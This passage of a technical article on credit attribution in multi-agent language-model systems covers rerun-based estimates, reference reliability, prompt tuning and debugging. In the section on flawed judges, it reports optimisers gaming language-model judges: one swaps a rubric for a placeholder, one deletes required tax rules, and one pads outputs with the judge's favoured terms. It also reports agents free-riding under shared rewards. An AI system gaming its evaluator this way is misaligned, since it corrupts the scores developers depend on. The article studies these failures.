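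The score also has to match the decision. In the medical audit mentioned earlier, Lu and colleagues took MDTeamGPT, a team of simulated doctors and reviewers built on GPT-5-mini, and replaced each agent's model with Qwen 3.5 27B. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08. Replacing the specialist's model also lowered accuracy slightly, but it raised the ethics score by 0.06, more than any other swap. Ranking the agents by accuracy gave almost the reverse of ranking them by ethics score.

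With 100 diagnostic questions, a change of 0.01 in accuracy is one question, so the accuracy ranking is uncertain. The result of combining replacements is more useful. Replacing the models of the specialist, the triage doctor and the reviewer of the doctors' reasoning together raised the ethics score by 4 points without lowering accuracy. Removing three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

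### Replacing one message

An attributor that scores one agent in one run makes a narrower claim than any of these averages. To test it, the developer can replace a single message and let the rest of the run continue. Chen and colleagues call their version C3. It starts at a decision point, where one agent is about to write one message:

1. It samples $n$ alternative messages from the agent, all based on the same earlier trace.
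2. It inserts each alternative in turn and lets the later agents finish the run $c$ times.
3. It compares each alternative's average score with the average for the other alternatives.

If $R_{j,m}$ is the score of the $m$th continuation after message $j$, the message's estimated value $\hat Q_j$ and its credit $\hat A_j$ are

$$\hat Q_j = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{m=1}^{c} R_{j,m}, \qquad \hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j}\hat Q_k$$

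For example, suppose four plans lead to 4, 3, 1 and 0 passes out of 4. Their values are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The best plan's credit is its value minus the average of the other three, or 1 - 0.33 = 0.67. The same calculation gives the other plans credits of 0.33, -0.33 and -0.67. If a difficult query lowers all four values equally, the credits don't change.

Chen and colleagues tested the estimates on a team of two agents, both based on the small model Qwen3-4B. A reasoner plans the solution to a mathematics problem and an actor writes it. To get a reference ranking, they continued each plan 16 more times. The ranking from C3's four continuations correlated at 0.69 with this reference. A second reference ranking, also from 16 continuations, correlated at 0.73 with the first, so four continuations were nearly as good as 16 by this measure.

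They also trained a critic to predict a plan's value from its text and the problem. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference, and training it on up to four times as much data did not close the gap. The critic was a small text encoder that could not solve the problems, so this result is weak evidence about a prompted language model, which could follow a plan and detect a wrong step.

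Credits from reruns can also be used to train agents, and in tests of C3 they helped more when messages were shorter. With messages limited to 512 tokens, C3 brought the team to 82.8% on MATH500, averaged over five seeds, compared with 74.5% when every message shared the run's score and 69.3% with a critic. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team already solved 88.5%, and C3 raised this only to 89.5%. The critic reached 88.9%, and the shared score reached 89.0% before training collapsed. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic in this setting because it reruns only the part of the workflow after the message being scored.

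### Removal and hidden state

As the careful and sloppy plans showed, a credit calculated by removing a message also includes the value of having the agent there at all. Chen and colleagues measured this value on 150 mathematics questions, using a team with a third agent that checked the answer. They compared the average score after the reasoner's own plans with the score after an empty plan. On questions where the plans differed in value and clearly influenced the answer, the average gap was only 0.02 because positive and negative gaps mostly cancelled out. Ignoring sign, the gaps averaged 0.20.

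Chance explains part of that 0.20. If each empty plan was run four times, the noise reported for this workflow would produce gaps of about 0.17 by itself. These numbers therefore don't show that the effect is large, but the argument that removal measures presence doesn't depend on them.

C3's estimates are correct on average only if the developer can restore everything that affects the rest of the run. Restoring the text is enough when the agents read nothing else. It isn't enough if an agent has already sent an email or changed a customer's record, because the continuation then starts under different conditions. She can also save and restore the database, or redraw any random component each time. If something that matters is neither saved nor redrawn, Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee, and repeating the run more often will not correct the error.

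### How well the reruns agree with themselves

Noise in the reference makes even a perfect attributor look worse. Split-half reliability measures this noise without extra runs. The developer splits each message's continuations into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves, ranks the alternatives separately from each half, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. She then averages the correlations over the decision points, leaving out points where either half gives every alternative the same score.

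Chen and colleagues did this for the first message in six workflows, with four alternatives and four continuations each.

| Workflow | Split-half reliability | Variance of the true values |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of 2 agents | 0.64 | 0.077 |
| 2 agents, two turns each | 0.46 | 0.031 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers, integrator | 0.28 | 0.025 |
| Chain of 3 agents | 0.16 | 0.014 |
| Chain of 5 agents | 0.15 | 0.011 |
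| Chain of 10 agents | 0.01 | 0.003 |

Reliability fell mainly because the alternatives became more alike in value. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, and nine others can make up for a poor restatement. The noise in a credit doesn't depend directly on the number of agents. If a single continuation's score has variance $\sigma^2$, the credit's noise has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,n}{c\,(n-1)}$$

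and the observed noise was 0.90 to 1.07 times this value in all six workflows.

The expected correlation between two separate averages of $c$ continuations is about $S/(S + \sigma^2/c)$, where $S$ is the variance of the true values. This formula matched the table, where each half has two continuations, to within 0.04. By this formula, the ten-agent chain would need roughly 150 continuations per message to reach a correlation of 0.7, and even that may be too few. For the two-agent chain, the formula gives 0.93 for two references of 16 continuations, but the actual correlation was 0.73, possibly because more continuations break ties between plans of almost equal value, which brings in decision points that are hard to rank. A developer should therefore measure the reliability of her reference instead of relying on the formula.

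### A check on a limited budget

Rerunning everything would make the attributor unnecessary, but the developer can check a random sample:

1. She chooses the change that matches the planned use. For prompt tuning, the alternatives should be messages written under different candidate prompts, with the teammates' prompts held fixed.
2. She draws 100 decision points at random from ordinary runs, including both passes and failures. She leaves out those whose state she cannot restore and reports how many there were.
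3. At each point she collects four alternative messages and continues each one nine times.
4. The attributor reads one of the nine runs, with its score, and gives the agent a credit. The other eight runs form the reference.
5. She calculates the rank correlation between the credits and the reference at each point and averages the results. She does the same for the identity attributor.
6. She splits the eight reference runs into halves to measure their reliability.

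This takes 3,600 continuations, most of them shorter than a full run. The attributor must not read a run that also counts towards the reference. Otherwise a lucky pass would raise both the credit and the reference value, and an attributor that copies the run's score would seem more accurate than it is.

Even with separate runs, copying the overall result produces a positive correlation, because a better message passes more often. The variances for the two-agent chain imply a correlation of about 0.68 between one pass/fail result and the plans' true values. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be poor there, and the identity attributor's figure shows what the developer could have got by just copying the result. When an agent's message goes straight to deterministic tests, the test result is exactly the message's value and copying it is correct, so the sample should concentrate on earlier agents.

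The reference's reliability limits how closely an attributor's scores can correlate with it. Suppose the two halves have a correlation of 0.5. By the standard formula $2r/(1+r)$, all eight runs together have a reliability of 0.67. An attributor whose scores matched the true values would then have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.67} = 0.82$ with the reference. This is higher than the 0.67 expected between two such references because both references would contain noise, while the true values contain none. For the same reason, an estimate could reach a correlation of about 0.85 with a reference from Chen and colleagues, even though their two references have a correlation of only 0.73 with each other.

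If the attributor then scores 0.55 and the identity attributor 0.45, most of the agreement could come from the global score. With four alternatives, a random ranking's correlation has a standard deviation of 0.58, so the average over 100 decision points has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.11. The developer should calculate the interval for the difference between the two attributors' scores, since both rank the same messages.

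A researcher can also remove the score's influence by comparing only pairs of messages whose runs had the same score when the attributor read them. An attributor that only copied the score would have to guess between the two messages, so it would pick the one with the higher reference value half the time. If it picks that message clearly more often, it is using information from the trace.

A low correlation counts against the attributor only if the reference is reliable. In the ten-agent chain, where the halves had a correlation of 0.01, even a perfect attributor's credits would look no better than random scores. For a reliable reference, the developer would need many more continuations, or alternatives that differ more in quality, such as a sound plan and one with a planted fault.

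## What copied credits do in use, and how to repair an attributor

The harm from copied credits depends on what the developer uses them for. In prompt tuning, they slow the search, and extra runs can make up for some of the loss. Extra runs don't help when she wants to remove an agent or find a bug, because credits that only repeat the overall result don't distinguish between the agents.

### Tuning prompts and training agents

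In prompt tuning, an attributor that copies the global score penalises good prompts for other agents' mistakes. At each step, Zehle's optimiser keeps six of each agent's nine prompts and drops three. With copied scores, every agent loses the prompts from the same three configurations, so one very bad coder prompt can also eliminate the planner and validator prompts that ran with it. In the additive model with four equal agents, the optimiser drops the best of nine planner prompts about 10% of the time, whereas with correct credits it would always keep that prompt.

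Yang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MAESTRO* that most methods for training teams of language models also reward the team as a whole. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists the resulting free-riding by idle agents among five recurring failures.

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a team in which one agent plans and another carries out the reasoning. During training, every turn received the same signal, based on the final answer. They measured a message's influence by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how much the predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. Afterwards, the reasoning agent had less influence and often copied the planner or wrote nothing. Accuracy on MATH500 went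 from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of only three questions.

The shared reward only partly explains the idling. If a message makes no difference to the result, training makes it more likely after passes and less likely after failures, and the two effects cancel on average. Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a step in the training formula that divides each run's signal by its number of turns. A turn in a successful two-turn run therefore counts twice as much as a turn in a successful four-turn run. Runs with an idle agent tend to be shorter, so training favours them. Zhang and colleagues also say that short runs get a lighter penalty when they fail, but the same division should make that penalty heavier. Removing the division reduced the idling but did not end it, so accurate credits alone might not end it either.

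### Removing agents and finding bugs

Suppose the programming team has a fourth agent, which tidies the code after the validator approves it and sometimes breaks it. The full team passes 80% of its runs. The table shows each agent's average credit from two kinds of echo when a pass counts as +1 and a failure as -1.

| Agent | Pass rate without it | Identity attributor | Echo with role weights |
|---|---|---|---|
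| Planner | 50% | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Coder | 0% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Validator | 60% | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Tidier | 84% | 0.6 | 0.24 |

The developer should remove the tidier, but the identity attributor gives her no reason to choose it. If she removed an agent at random, the pass rate would fall to 48.5% on average. The echo with role weights ranks the agents, but the ranking comes entirely from the weights. If she followed that ranking, she would remove the validator, and the pass rate would fall to 60%.

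Good rankings can improve a workflow. Lu and colleagues used reruns to pick the best agent to drop, and removing it raised success on WorkBench by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%. On PlanCraft, success was 44.2% when only the three highest-ranked agents got new prompts, compared with 41.5% when every agent did.

In debugging, an attributor that copies the overall result assigns blame to every agent in a failed run, so the developer still has to check them all. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats blame as a guess to test. It splits the log wherever the agents made a new plan, and a language model names a suspect step in each part. It then edits the plan or instruction at that step and reruns the workflow from there. This turned 18% and 28% of failures into successes on two sets of general tasks, and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. *CausalFlow* (2026) also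 edits single steps and reruns what follows.

A successful rerun doesn't prove that the edited agent alone caused the failure. Ma and colleagues found that different edits could repair the same failure. The rerun could also pass by luck, so the developer should run the unedited version as many times as the edited one and compare the results.

### Lessons that record bad luck

Some agents write a lesson after each run and read it before the next one. If the lesson depends too much on the result, the agent can end up advising itself against a good decision that failed by chance. *Lessons from Luck* tested this with 11 language models, each working as a single agent.

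The study invented 256 recurring tasks, each with two interchangeable tools. A log showed that one tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent used one of the tools, and the study decided whether it succeeded or hit a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the previous result and one note, and chose a tool for the next run. These were the choices after the better tool had failed by chance:

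| Note in memory | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| Lesson written from a success | 0.4% |
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% |
| Same, with a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand | 7.5% |
| Same, with one neutral set of instructions for successes and failures | 3.1% |

The lesson from the failure contained no new evidence, since every session could see the log and the previous result. After reading it, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The average effect was 4.2 points when the log included a note that failures were independent, and 18.1 points when it didn't. Without the note, switching tools was less clearly a mistake, because a recent failure might have meant that the tool had broken.

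Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, models chose it again 0.4% of the time when given the lesson and 0.3% when given an irrelevant fact. The study therefore shows that models record bad luck as a mistake, but gives no similar evidence that they mistake good luck for skill. An agent without a log of each tool's past results might be easier to mislead.

When a run fails, ReasoningBank instructs the model to work out why, which may encourage it to find fault with a sound decision. The two changes to the instructions reduced the problem on average, but neither worked for every model. With Mistral Large 4, the rate was 16.9% with the original instructions, 18.4% with the reminder and 15.2% with the neutral instructions. All the failures were due to chance, so the study can't show whether these changes would also suppress useful lessons about real faults.

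### An optimiser with a flawed judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what happened when optimisers rewrote prompts to improve scores that depended on language-model judges. It draws on field experience with production systems, mostly for reviewing contracts. The test sets had 9 to 100 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run.

In one system, a judge rated code from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 every time. Because 3 was close to the average reference rating, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder.

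In another case, a data error labelled a contract as acceptable even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly objected, the judge marked the objection as wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. A third optimiser filled an agent's explanations with the judge's preferred terms. The agent's pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but it was no better at finding defects.

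An attributor that copies the global score passes on its flaws, such as the wrong label on the contract. One that reads the trace adds its own biases, which an optimiser can learn to exploit. The developer should therefore keep new prompts only if they improve the global score. Wahi's system makes a similar check and reversed six changes in about fifty iterations, including one that had cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

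### Why copying goes unnoticed, and when it is acceptable

Credits of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 look like measurements, and a long trace nearly always contains something that seems to justify them. Language models can also give confident reasons for bad judgments. One of Wahi's judges gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live credentials and silently discarded errors, and praised the library's error handling as defensive.

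The team may also keep improving. In Zehle's equal-token comparison, copied scores still raised accuracy by about ten points, so a developer who saw only that rise would have little reason to suspect the credits.

The same result is a good argument for accepting copied scores in prompt tuning. They need no attributor calls, and the optimiser has no attributor to exploit. They also work better in small teams, where teammates add less noise. In the additive model, the better of two prompts gets the higher copied score 75% of the time in a team of two and 67% of the time in a team of four.

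The developer could reduce this noise by changing the teammates between queries, which CANTANTE doesn't do. She could rotate the nine prompts over nine queries, so that each planner prompt works once with every coder prompt and once with every validator prompt. This still takes nine runs per query, but all the planner prompts have the same teammates overall, so the teammates' effects cancel in the additive model. However, each complete team runs on only one query, so she would need more runs to choose the final team. Zehle did not test this design, and it would work less well if some prompts are good only in combination.

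### Reading the tests together

Each test can miss faults that another would catch, so the developer should look at the results together. The diagnoses below follow from how the tests work, and no experiment has checked them as a set.

| Pattern | Likely fault | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Credits barely vary among runs with equal scores, and silent faults don't lower them | Copying the result | Ask for credits before showing the score |
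| Credits vary on failures, but every agent gets full credit on passes | A habit of crediting everyone on success | Change the worked example |
| Credits vary at equal scores, but not in the same way when the attributor reads the runs again | Noise | Compare more runs at once and average several readings |
| Credits follow an agent's place in the list | Position bias | Shuffle the list for each call |
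| A planted fault lowers an innocent agent's credit the most | Mixed-up names or a favourite suspect | Put each agent's name beside its output, then repeat the test with neutral names |
| The attributor catches loud faults but misses silent ones | Explaining the result instead of judging the work | Ask for an assessment of each agent first |
| Credits pass these tests but tune the team no better than copied scores | Noise, a bottleneck or one dominant agent | Use the copied score for tuning |
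| Credits disagree with reruns, and the reruns disagree with each other | An unreliable reference | Add reruns before changing the attributor |

### What the repairs cost

To keep the result from shaping the credits, the developer can ask for the credits twice, first without the global score and then with it. If attribution takes a fifth of the tokens in each step, doubling it means the same token budget covers about 17% fewer steps. The anchoring experiments make this repair plausible, but they did not test it on credits for several agents. It also won't help if the attributor can infer the result without seeing the score.

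Wahi tested a related change, having a judge write its reasons before its rating. Exact agreement with the reference ratings rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five of the 54 code directories. Four earlier rounds of rewriting the rubric had brought no improvement. A language model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings. Zehle's attributor already writes its reasons first.

Zehle tested different numbers of runs per group, but with only one seed. Groups of three did far better than pairs, while groups of five scored just 0.8 points higher than groups of three, which could easily be chance. The attributor reads each run once whatever the group size, so larger groups need fewer calls but longer prompts. Five runs of the four-agent mathematics team could reach 10,240 tokens before the instructions are added.

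Shuffling the agents' order for each query adds almost no work. An attributor that gives extra credit to the last agent on the list will still do so, but averaging over queries will spread that advantage across all the agents. This repair is supported only by reasoning and has not been tested.

Averaging three independent readings reduces random error by about 42%. The closest test of this is Lu and colleagues' majority vote over three predictions of how a team would perform without some of its agents. The vote ranked the smaller teams more accurately in three of four team structures, but it did not make the predicted success rates more accurate, and it tripled the judge's cost. The developer should shuffle the order of the runs or agents between readings.

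The developer could correct the one-sided worked example in Zehle's prompt by adding a successful run like run D, with a negative credit for the planner. This would add a few hundred tokens to each call. The fix is untested, but small changes to a prompt can matter. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in each log and added a short reminder of the labelling rules. On the hand-built teams in Who&When, these changes raised GPT-4o's accuracy at finding the faulty step from 6% to 24%.

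Rerunning the workflow is the most direct way to settle a disputed credit, such as one that changed sharply when the attributor was given the score. Ma and colleagues tested reruns for debugging, but only reasoning supports using them to correct an attributor's credits. The developer has to use reruns sparingly. If she disputed 27 of the 270 credits from one CANTANTE step and, for each one, continued the run four times with the original message and four times with a replacement, she would need 216 continuations, more than twice the step's 90 runs. If two agents do the same job, she should also rerun the workflow with both removed, because removing one at a time undervalues both.
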